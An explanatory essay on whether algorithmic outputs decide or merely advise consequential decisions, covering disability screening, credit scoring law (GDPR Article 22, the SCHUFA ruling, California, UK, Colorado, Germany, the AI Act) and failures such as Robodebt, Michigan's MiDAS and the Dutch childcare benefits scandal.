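# When AI output should decide a case and when it should only advise

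## How an AI output becomes a decision

Governments, courts, hospitals and companies use computer systems to help decide individual cases, such as whether a person gets a disability pension, whether a defendant waits for trial in jail, or which patient a doctor sees first. The system takes in facts about the person and produces an output, such as a score, a category or a recommended action. Some systems apply rules that officials wrote. Others use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in records of past cases and applies them to new ones. People tend to call both kinds AI, and both raise the question of what happens to the output next.

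An output is *determinative* when it settles the outcome of a case unless someone later reverses it. It is *advisory* when a person weighs it with other evidence and is free, in law and in practice, to reject it. The difference matters most for *consequential decisions*, which substantially affect a person's liberty, health, income, housing, work or legal position.

### One claim from start to finish

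The Social Security Administration (SSA), the United States agency that pays disability benefits, has used a predictive model on new claims nationwide since 2008. *Quick Disability Determination Cases* (Koudou and Dely, 2022), by two SSA researchers, describes the route a claim takes. Suppose a warehouse worker with advanced cancer applies. Staff at a local SSA office check the non-medical requirements, such as income or payroll contributions. This is the first point where a person can step in. The worker can correct a wrong date or add a missing hospital, and the staff can query an entry.

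If the worker passes, the file goes to a state agency that makes the medical decision. Before an examiner there reviews the application, the model screens it. According to the Social Security Administration's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*, the model flags claims where a favourable determination is "highly likely" and the medical evidence is readily available, which is a narrower test than whether the worker is disabled. Officials choose the threshold for a flag, and by changing it they can affect thousands of cases at once without seeing any of them. One way to set the threshold is to target a share of claims to flag. The SSA aimed for 3.8% in fiscal year 2009 and raised the target in steps to 6.5% by 2015. In 2020 the model flagged 7.1%, or about 148,000 of 2.1 million claims.

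The flag speeds up the claim. Within one working day, the state agency assigns it to an examiner experienced in priority cases, who applies the usual medical standard and may refuse the claim. The federal regulation, reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025), requires this examiner to make the determination. The agency then notifies the worker of the result. If the examiner refuses the claim, the worker can ask the state agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge, the SSA's Appeals Council and finally a federal court. People can change the result at each of these four stages, if the worker has the strength to reach them.

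The flag is therefore advisory about whether the worker gets benefits, but it nearly determines how long the worker waits. In 2020 the median flagged claim took 13 days and the median unflagged claim took 100. The wait matters for this group because many die soon after applying. Among adults who applied in fiscal year 2015 and eventually got benefits, 32.1% of those with a flag died within a year of applying, against 4.5% of those without. A dying applicant whom the model misses may still get through quickly on a second fast track, Compassionate Allowances. But the appeals that Koudou and Dely list are for people who were refused benefits, so they don't help someone whose claim is approved slowly.

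So one output can be advisory for one decision and determinative for another, and asking whether "the system" is automated will not reveal this. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), writing about automation in general, separate four kinds of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The SSA's software analyses the claim and sets its place in the queue, but it does not choose who gets the money.

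### The range from advice to final decision

The weakest role an AI output can have is *information only*, where it points to something worth checking but proposes no outcome. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* describes a tool like this in Michigan. The software looks for inconsistencies in food assistance cases before the state approves them, and a caseworker then takes over. The state used it for 17,500 reviews in three months. Nevada has a similar system, and West Virginia expects to have one fully running by early 2027. Officials in all three states say that caseworkers still make the decisions.

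A *recommendation* goes further by favouring an outcome, but nothing happens until a person acts. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers then chose between custody and a rehabilitation programme. The case appears in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

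A *default* is an output that stands unless someone overrides it. An *override* is a human decision that departs from what the output recommends. Polish job centres worked this way between 2014 and 2019. According to Niklas in *Profiling the unemployed*, the software took 24 facts about each jobseeker, gave each fact between zero and eight points, and used the total to assign the person to one of three profiles. The profile determined which kinds of help the person could apply for, but a clerk could change the profile.

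An output that is *binding with appeal* stands as the decision unless the affected person gets it reversed. Marie Noon of Michigan qualified for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people who are poor or disabled, but an error in the state's benefits system led to a refusal in 2025. *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) reports that reversing the refusal took months of pushback and that Noon wanted to give up several times.

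The *final* output comes last and cannot be reversed. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives an example from private life: a social media user whose platform removed their account without explanation or any chance to appeal.

The outputs along this range differ in who must act to stop a wrong one from taking effect. Information or a recommendation has no effect unless the official acts on it. A default takes effect unless the official overrides it, and a binding output stands unless the claimant challenges it. Turning a recommendation into a default matters so much, even though it can look like a detail of screen design, because a busy official who does nothing then accepts the output instead of rejecting it.

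### Followed 98 times in 100

A housing office might use software to recommend whether staff should grant or refuse each application. The staff manual calls the recommendation advice and leaves the decision to the caseworker. If an auditor pulls 100 files and finds that caseworkers followed the software in 98, the recommendations seem to be deciding cases in practice, and an applicant could fairly question whether the caseworkers' review adds anything.

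Police in Spain ask women who report violence by a partner a series of questions, and a program called VioGén turns the answers into a risk score that guides how much protection each woman gets. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that police are trained to overrule the score when the evidence calls for it, but accept it about 95% of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces a 95% figure to a 2014 study, so the number may be an old one that people keep repeating. Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, concludes from the same percentage that an algorithm is making the decision. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the Spanish government announced a major overhaul in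 January 2025.

The worry behind the audit's conclusion is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Experiments have found it in experienced radiologists, among others. The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts an output primarily because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, and it borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to build its safeguards accordingly.

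But a count of agreements cannot show why people agreed. One caseworker in the housing office might read the whole file and reach a view before opening the recommendation. Another might never open the file, rejecting only the two recommendations in 100 that look odd at a glance and signing the rest. If the software is right 98 times in 100 and the first caseworker is always right, both will agree with it in 98 files out of 100. Eticas may well be correct about VioGén, but the 95% figure is not enough to show it.

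Evidence about how staff work is more informative. The EDPS found that advisers in Poland had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Niklas describes differences among clerks using the same software. Many treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, some treated the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis, and others adjusted the profile to suit what the jobseeker expected. Such adjustments would raise the number of overrides without anyone having checked whether the score was right, so a high override rate doesn't prove careful review either.

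### A thousand claims

A hypothetical example shows what the auditor would need to know. For each of 1,000 benefit claims, a program estimates the probability that the claimant qualifies. Investigators later determine whether each claimant did qualify.

| Estimated probability of qualifying | Claims | Qualify | Do not qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |
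| 5% | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 610 | 390 |

The program is well *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often claims qualify. Of the claims it put at 90%, 90% did qualify, and the other rows of the table match in the same way. Calibration is useful, but a calibrated program can still be uninformative. A program that gave every claimant 61%, the share who qualified overall, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling claimants apart.

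To turn probabilities into decisions the office needs a *decision threshold*, the probability at which the preferred action changes. Say it approves every claim above 50%. It then approves 700 people, of whom 130 do not qualify. These are *false positives*, cases where the system found the thing it was looking for and the thing was not there. It refuses 300 people, 40 of whom do qualify, and these are *false negatives*. ("Positive" does not mean good news. For a program that looks for fraud, a false positive is an innocent person under suspicion.)

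The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let *w* be the harm from a wrongful payment and *r* the harm from a wrongful refusal, in any unit the office can defend. If a claimant qualifies with probability *p*, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *w* from approving and *p* × *r* from refusing, so approval is better when *p* is greater than *w* / (*w* + *r*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If turning away a person in need is four times as bad as a wrongful payment, the threshold drops to 20%, and the same program produces 200 false positives and 10 false negatives. If a wrongful payment is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 80%, and the program produces 50 false positives and 160 false negatives.

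American states now have a financial stake in this ratio. Under the federal tax and spending law that Blake describes, most states with a food-assistance payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay part of the cost of benefits. Michael Ryan, a finance writer whom Blake quotes, notes that the main error rate leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly rejected. So a state that considered only its own costs would set *r* too low, and its threshold would gradually rise.

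Spain's Interior Ministry says that about 8% of women with a "negligible" score and 14% of those with a "low" one reported further harm. If "low" stands for a chance of about one in seven, the score is well calibrated, and the problem is the threshold, which gives a woman at that risk only light protection. The Star also reports a judicial review of 98 homicides in which 55 of the women had scored negligible or low. Judging the score by that number requires knowing what share of all the women assessed had those scores.

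To judge the housing office's review from how often staff follow the software, the auditor also needs the software's error rate and a record of which recommendations staff overrode. Suppose the software performs like the program in the table with a threshold of 50%, so that 170 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong. Staff who follow it in 98% of cases override it 20 times. Even if every override corrects an error, 150 errors go through, so the review misses most of them. Now suppose the software is wrong only 20 times in 1,000. Flawless reviewers would follow it in 98% of cases, but so would reviewers who override 20 correct recommendations and let all 20 errors pass. Those reviewers would make 40 wrong decisions where the software alone would have made 20.

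Outsiders seldom have either. Michigan, for example, has not disclosed how often its food-assistance tool wrongly flags a case. There are also some errors that no reviewer could catch. The 50 unqualified claimants in the top row of the table may have files that look just like those of the other 450. A person can improve on the output only with evidence that the program lacked or misread.

### Rules, predictions and judgements

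The table is based on the assumption that there is a fact about who qualifies. The kind of question the output answers determines whether such a fact exists and when anyone can know it.

Some questions can be answered by applying a *fixed rule*, such as whether a household's income is below the limit. The answer is right or wrong when it is given, and anyone with the rule and the facts can check it. The case for binding output is strongest here because software applies a rule the same way every time. Errors are still possible. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* notes that programmers can make mistakes when turning policy into code, or decide for themselves what a vague policy means. It also describes an assessment for state-funded home care that asked about foot problems. The assessor recorded that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. The entry was true, but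 it led to an absurd result because the form had no place to record the amputation.

Other questions call for a *prediction*, such as whether a man will attack his wife again. Nobody can check the answer on the day of the decision, and one case proves little afterwards, since an attack wouldn't show that an estimated risk of 14% was wrong. The argument for a binding prediction therefore has to rest on results over many cases, and a person may object to it even when those results are good. The chapter gives the hypothetical example of a highly skilled driver who pays more for insurance because other owners of red sports cars crash. It also matters what the program predicts. The chapter describes a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of software that chose patients for extra care. The software predicted patients' medical costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. It underestimated how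 much Black patients would benefit because the health system spent less on them than on equally sick patients of other races.

No later event can show that a *value judgement* was correct. Examples include whether a family's hardship excuses a late application and how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment. A program can learn to imitate people's past answers, as essay-grading software imitates teachers, but its accuracy then measures how closely it agrees with those people. It may also reach that agreement in ways they would reject, such as by rewarding long words. Making its output binding raises the question of who has the authority to judge, which better data cannot answer. The ratio of *w* to *r* is also a value judgement, so every threshold depends on one, even in a purely predictive system.

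Real cases mix rules, predictions and judgments. To get disability benefits, a worker's income or contributions must meet set limits, which is a rule. Doctors must expect the impairment to last at least a year or end in death, which is a prediction. For a child, the law requires "marked and severe functional limitations", and somebody has to judge what counts as marked. The SSA's model only predicts what an examiner will conclude about these requirements. If its flag were binding, the agency would grant benefits to people because their claims resembled earlier successful ones, and even accurate predictions of the examiners' conclusions would not show that those conclusions were right.

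## How the law tells a binding output from advice

Several laws attach special duties to decisions that software makes, so courts and regulators have to determine whether software made a particular decision. This is easy when no person takes part, but harder when a person signs every decision and nearly always accepts what the software proposed. Laws treat that situation differently, as the example of a loan application can show.

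Suppose a nurse asks a bank for a loan of €10,000. The bank buys a score from a credit agency, whose software estimates how likely she is to repay. She gets 31 out of 100. Under the bank's manual, any score below 40 is a reason to refuse, but clerks must also weigh payslips, savings and anything else in the file. Last year clerks refused 980 of the 1,000 applicants who scored below 40, and a clerk now refuses the nurse too.

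### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. EU courts treat the article as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if the person never invokes the right.

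The article applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the effect of the nurse's refusal is serious enough, and the dispute would be about whether the decision rested solely on automated processing.

A solely automated decision is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

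On a plain reading, these rules do not apply to the bank, because a clerk refused the loan. European data protection authorities closed part of that gap in their revised 2018 guidelines. Under these, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data. The bank would therefore have to show what its clerks do with a file, and the 980 refusals alone would not settle the matter.

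### When the score itself is the decision

The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court papers as OQ. SCHUFA, a private credit agency, had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court whether producing a score could itself count as a decision.

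In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The processing was automated because software at SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the score. The judges also held that a score with such a "determining role" significantly affects the applicant, relying on a Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

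The judges placed the decision before any bank clerk had seen the file, so they did not need to examine what the clerks did or find them careless. This makes the 980 refusals much more useful to the nurse as evidence, because they suggest that a low score leads to a refusal. If it does, the credit agency needs one of the three exceptions.

The Court of Justice of the EU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its scoring to the applicant. The bank might have to, but it generally could not, because it would not know how the agency arrived at the score. OQ had already tried and failed to get a full explanation from the agency.

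SCHUFA's objection still has some force. Lenders were formally free to weigh other factors, and each could choose its own cut-off. The nurse's score of 31 might mean a refusal at one bank and a loan at another, and it is odd to say that the agency made a decision whose outcome it does not know. The judges answered that formal freedom cannot be enough, because companies could then avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another sign the decision. Wisconsin's Supreme Court was more willing to rely on a judge's freedom to disagree. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), it allowed risk scores at sentencing as long as they were not determinative.

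A stronger form of the objection is that low scores and refusals may have a common cause. If the nurse's payslips show that she cannot afford the loan, a clerk who never saw the score would refuse her too. The judges did not have to deal with this, because they took the facts from the Wiesbaden court. A bank that wanted to raise this objection could compare applicants just above and below the cut-off of 40. If clerks usually lend to people who score 41 and refuse people with similar payslips who score 39, the score mainly determines the decision. If the refusal rate barely changes at the cut-off, the other evidence probably matters more.

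The ruling leaves much open. It concerned three parties, and the argument about the missing explanation is weaker when a bank runs its own scoring software and can explain it. It was also unclear whether SCHUFA could rely on an exception, because the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German statute on scoring, which regulated the use of scores but not their production.

### The proposed change to Article 22

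In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The 2018 guidelines read "necessary" in the contract exception narrowly, so a bank that could reach the same goal by less intrusive means could not rely on the exception. Under the proposal, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The Commission also wanted to rewrite the article as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed.

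EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition into a permission with conditions. It warned that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted the rewriting but accepted most of the looser reading of "necessary". In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the compromise keeps a prohibition with limited exemptions. But the note also describes a recital (a passage that guides how courts read the law) under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to make it.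 A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) adds that a company with several equally effective automated options should choose the less intrusive one. Because this compares only automated options, it would not require the bank to consider using a clerk.

The bank could rely on the contract exception and let software refuse the nurse, as long as she could ask for a person to review the decision afterwards. Clerks who now open every file would then open only the files of people who complain.

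None of this is law yet, and the existing Article 22 applies until the institutions adopt a change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that negotiations on the final text must wait until the European Parliament agrees its own position.

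### California and the United Kingdom

In California, the distinction depends on what the person reviewing the output does. The state's privacy agency completed its rules in 2025, and businesses that already use automated tools for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

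If the clerk meets all three requirements, the scoring tool falls outside the rules, even if the clerk agrees with it 98% of the time. Otherwise, the nurse is entitled to a notice before the bank uses the tool and to information about how it reached its result. She can also opt out, with some exceptions. For example, a business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a qualified person. In practice, the rules would not cover much of an ordinary bank loan, because California's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers. American law on clinical software also depends partly on whether a clinician can independently check the basis for a recommendation.

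This approach gives companies a good reason to make human review real, but also a reason to describe a weak review as real, and each company is the first to judge its own review. An earlier draft would have been harder for companies to avoid because it also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the agency dropped that part.

The UK test also depends on the reviewer's involvement, but the consequences are milder than under the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with provisions that have been in force since February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far profiling (the automated evaluation of a person) produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

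UK law now generally permits solely automated decisions with significant effects, but still restricts those that use sensitive data, much as before. If the clerk's part in the nurse's case was not meaningful, the bank has not broken the law simply by automating the refusal. But it must tell her about the decision and let her make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling, but they don't have to follow it because it came after the UK left the EU.

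### Colorado

In Colorado, a clerk's careful review of a score does not exempt the score from the law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that businesses use to "materially influence" a consequential decision in fields such as lending, employment, housing and public benefits. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026, and it replaces a 2024 act, according to its official page, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

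To "materially influence" a decision, an output must be more than a trivial factor in making it and must also affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. A score that appears on the clerk's screen but never changes a result would fail the second test. The nurse's score probably passes both, since the manual makes it a reason to refuse and clerks seem to act on it. It could pass even if the clerk read every payslip and found the decision difficult. The attorney general may issue rules on the phrase, including presumptions and examples.

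The bank must tell the nurse that it uses the tool before doing so, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of refusing her, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. She can then ask to correct false data, but the act does not require the bank to correct a prediction or a score. She can also ask for *meaningful human review*. The reviewer needs authority to approve, modify or override the decision and must meet four conditions:

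- The reviewer considers the relevant primary evidence that is available.
- The reviewer has training in how to conduct the review.
- The reviewer "does not default to the system output".
- The reviewer has enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

A clerk who looked only at the score would fail the evidence condition, and one who read the payslips without knowing what the score leaves out would fail the information condition. The rule against defaulting is the hardest to check because it concerns a habit of mind, but an investigator could look at how the clerk handles files in which the score and the payslips conflict.

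The bank must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. A bank might argue that an hour of a trained reviewer's time costs more than the bank would earn on a small loan. If the attorney general accepted that argument, the people who borrow least would have the weakest right to a review. The attorney general must adopt rules on this part of the act by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin.

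The act's definition of a consequential decision also excludes activities relating to "technologies used for fraud prevention", which can matter a great deal to an applicant. Suppose the bank refused the nurse because its software had flagged her as a possible identity thief after she moved house. She would be no better off than after a low score, but the bank could argue that the act entitled her to neither an explanation nor a review. The exclusion goes on to list identity verification, monitoring and reporting controls "required under state or federal law", and it is unclear whether those last words limit the whole list or only its final item. There is good reason to keep the details of fraud checks secret, since fraudsters could use them, but this does not justify denying an innocent applicant a second look by a person.

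Tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review are also excluded. The exclusion made more sense when such tools did little more than sort documents. A language model that summarises the nurse's file could leave out her regular overtime pay, and a conscientious clerk who relied on the summary would refuse her even though no tool had scored her.

If the bank ignores the new act, the nurse cannot sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 that office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The AI company xAI had sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department joined the case. One of the main targets was the 2024 act's duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The new act has no such duty and leaves discrimination claims to existing law.

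### Discretion in German administrative law

Germany also has a rule that depends on the kind of decision, Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act. It covers public authorities, so suppose the nurse applies to a city's hardship fund instead of a bank. The city may decide entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between outcomes, as in "the city may grant a loan". It has a margin of judgement when it must apply an open-ended standard and courts give its assessment some latitude.

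If the fund's rules entitle every resident with an income below €1,500 to a loan of €500, a statute can let software approve or refuse applications. If the city "may" help residents in hardship, section 35a keeps software from deciding alone, even if evidence shows that its predictions are accurate. The section therefore roughly matches the distinction between fixed rules and value judgements. Legislators can still depart from section 35a in particular fields. German tax offices can issue fully automated assessments when nothing in the case needs an official's attention, and taxpayers can ask for an official to look at their case by writing in a free-text field on the return. Social benefits law has a similar rule that does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions.

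Section 35a covers only decisions that are entirely automatic, so it has little bearing on a city clerk who follows the score 98% of the time. But German courts can annul a decision when an authority had discretion and failed to use it. A clerk who refuses the nurse because of the score, without considering an exception, may have made that mistake. The clerk has to exercise the choice that the law left to the authority, and agreeing or disagreeing with the software is not enough to do that.

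### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design and use of the scoring system whether its output decides or advises. Software that evaluates a person's creditworthiness counts as high-risk unless it is used to detect financial fraud. Under Article 14, developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. A separate article requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

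These duties would help a clerk who wanted to disagree with the nurse's score, but they do not require the clerk to reach an independent view in every case. A bank could provide a well-designed way to override scores that no clerk ever uses. The duties also will not help soon. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* reports that the two institutions made a deal to amend the act on 7 May 2026. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the law firm NautaDutilh, dates the deal to 22 June and reports that the deal moves the start of the duties for standalone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028.

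### The same refusal with three different clerks

The nurse's legal position depends on how the clerk worked. Every case in the table assumes a low score from an outside agency, and only the clerk's role differs. The table omits the AI Act, because the Act's duties do not depend on that role, and does not account for California's exemption for financial data.

| Law | Software refuses with no clerk | Clerk signs without opening the file | Clerk studies the file and weighs the score |
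|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Applies | Applies if the score has a determining role | Applies only if the score still has a determining role |
| California | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| United Kingdom | Applies | Applies | Does not apply if the involvement is meaningful |
| Colorado | Applies | Applies | Applies if the score affects the outcome |
| Germany, section 35a (public lender) | Allowed only by law and without discretion | Probably does not apply, but the refusal may be unlawful for unused discretion | Does not apply |

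In California and the UK, the nurse would need to know how the clerk handled her file before she could tell whether she had any of these rights, and the bank holds that information. In Colorado, she has to show only that the score mattered, which is easier, and the bank must describe the score's role without being asked. But Colorado's duties also apply to banks whose clerks already review every file carefully.

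## Automated decisions about benefits

If a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, they can try another bank, but people who depend on public benefits have no other agency to turn to. The benefits agency can also often take money from their wages or tax refunds before anyone hears an appeal.

### Robodebt

The Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to recover social security payments between July 2015 and November 2019, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The software compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported each fortnight to Centrelink, the benefits agency, with the pay that their employers had reported to the tax office, often as a single total for a whole job or year. If the two did not match and the person supplied no further details, the software spread the employer's total evenly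 over the fortnights and treated the result as real income.

Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so the method worked only for people with steady pay. Suppose a shop worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her employer's record shows A$26,000 for the year. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

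| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights (working) | Next 13 fortnights (on benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$150 |
| False overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayment comes to A$5,850, and a 10% penalty would raise it to A$6,435, although she owes nothing. The annual total and the division are both correct. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while on benefit would really owe the debt, but the software could not tell her from that person because their tax records would be identical.

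If the software had used the correct end date for the shop worker's job, it would have averaged her pay over the 13 fortnights she worked and avoided the error. Averaging would still have produced errors for a casual worker whose hours changed every week. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the academic year and the tax year differ.

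According to the inquiry's report, part of which Self-Employed Australia reprinted, compliance officers used to talk to recipients, examine the file and require information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, recipients were given an income figure and had to disprove it or face a debt, with the penalty added automatically. For many, that meant finding payslips from years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that some people could not respond because of disability or distress, and that the file markers meant to protect vulnerable people often lapsed. A settlement notice from Services Australia (2025), the agency that now runs Centrelink, lists debt collectors and the seizure of tax refunds among the ways the money was recovered.

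The error was public knowledge. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunal members rejected averaging in case after case, but each ruling cancelled only the debt in dispute, and Centrelink kept using the method. In November 2019 the government conceded a court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had pursued, and stopped raising debts on averages alone.

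The Australian government then admitted that it had lacked a proper legal basis for debts of at least A$1.7 billion against about 400,000 people, according to the law firm Maurice Blackburn, and promised to refund about A$751 million. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million. The Royal Commission later uncovered new evidence about what ministers and officials had known, so Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set the 2021 settlement aside and approved a new one, calling the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". The New Daily (2026) puts the new settlement at A$548.5 million and the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

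### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake and also accused claimants of fraud. In October 2013 it began using MiDAS, software that compared unemployment claims with employers' wage records. In some cases the program spread a worker's pay evenly over a quarter, so a person who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have been working while claiming.

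When the program found a mismatch, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire about whether they had meant to mislead the agency. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when they found work. If no answer came within about ten days, or if the person picked certain answers, the program could record a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. Fraud requires intent, and the program treated a missing answer as evidence of intent. The person then owed the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, which the agency could take from wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned of the finding when the agency took their money, after the time to appeal had run out.

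A federal lawsuit in 2015 and later audits pushed the agency to review its fraud findings up to August 2015. Of the 40,195 findings the software had made alone, 85% were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which an employee had played some part. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false. Some of the people wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have been overpaid by honest mistake and owe the money back.

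The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, but they may have handled different kinds of cases, which could partly explain the gap. The 44% error rate still shows that an agency can put a person in the process and be wrong nearly half the time.

The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and had refunded about $21 million by 2017. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process, and the state then agreed to pay another $20 million.

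### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Robodebt and MiDAS produced findings about the past, which payslips could in principle refute, whereas the Arkansas system determined how much help a disabled person needed, and no document could prove its result wrong in the same way.

The state pays for carers who help people wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used professional judgement to set their weekly hours. After that, a nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire, but software used the answers to assign the person to one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. The nurse could not change the result. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The amputee whom an assessor recorded as having no foot problems was also in this programme.

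Some people gained hours, and the state defended the software as more consistent than nurses, who could give different hours to people with similar needs. That is a fair argument for a fixed rule, but the software did not apply its own rule correctly. Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and when the state had to explain individual results in court, it became clear that the program mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. None of them could have found the error from the letter announcing the cut, because it did not explain the calculation.

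The courts decided the matter on procedural grounds. In 2016, a federal judge ordered the state to give people better explanations. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld an order that blocked the system for the people who had sued, because they were likely to show that officials had adopted it without proper public notice. A trial judge struck the rule down for that reason in 2018, and the state moved to a different assessment the next year. No court barred software from setting a person's hours, so a state that followed the right procedure could have made the same cuts lawfully.

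### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Officials and judges did much of the damage in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which innocent parents were accused of fraud. An algorithm was also involved, and the scandal is often attributed to it.

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare and checked later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for the risk of errors, and officials manually checked the highest-scoring ones. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The score did not itself stop a payment or create a debt, but officials did not know why a file had scored highly, which made it hard to do anything except look for something wrong.

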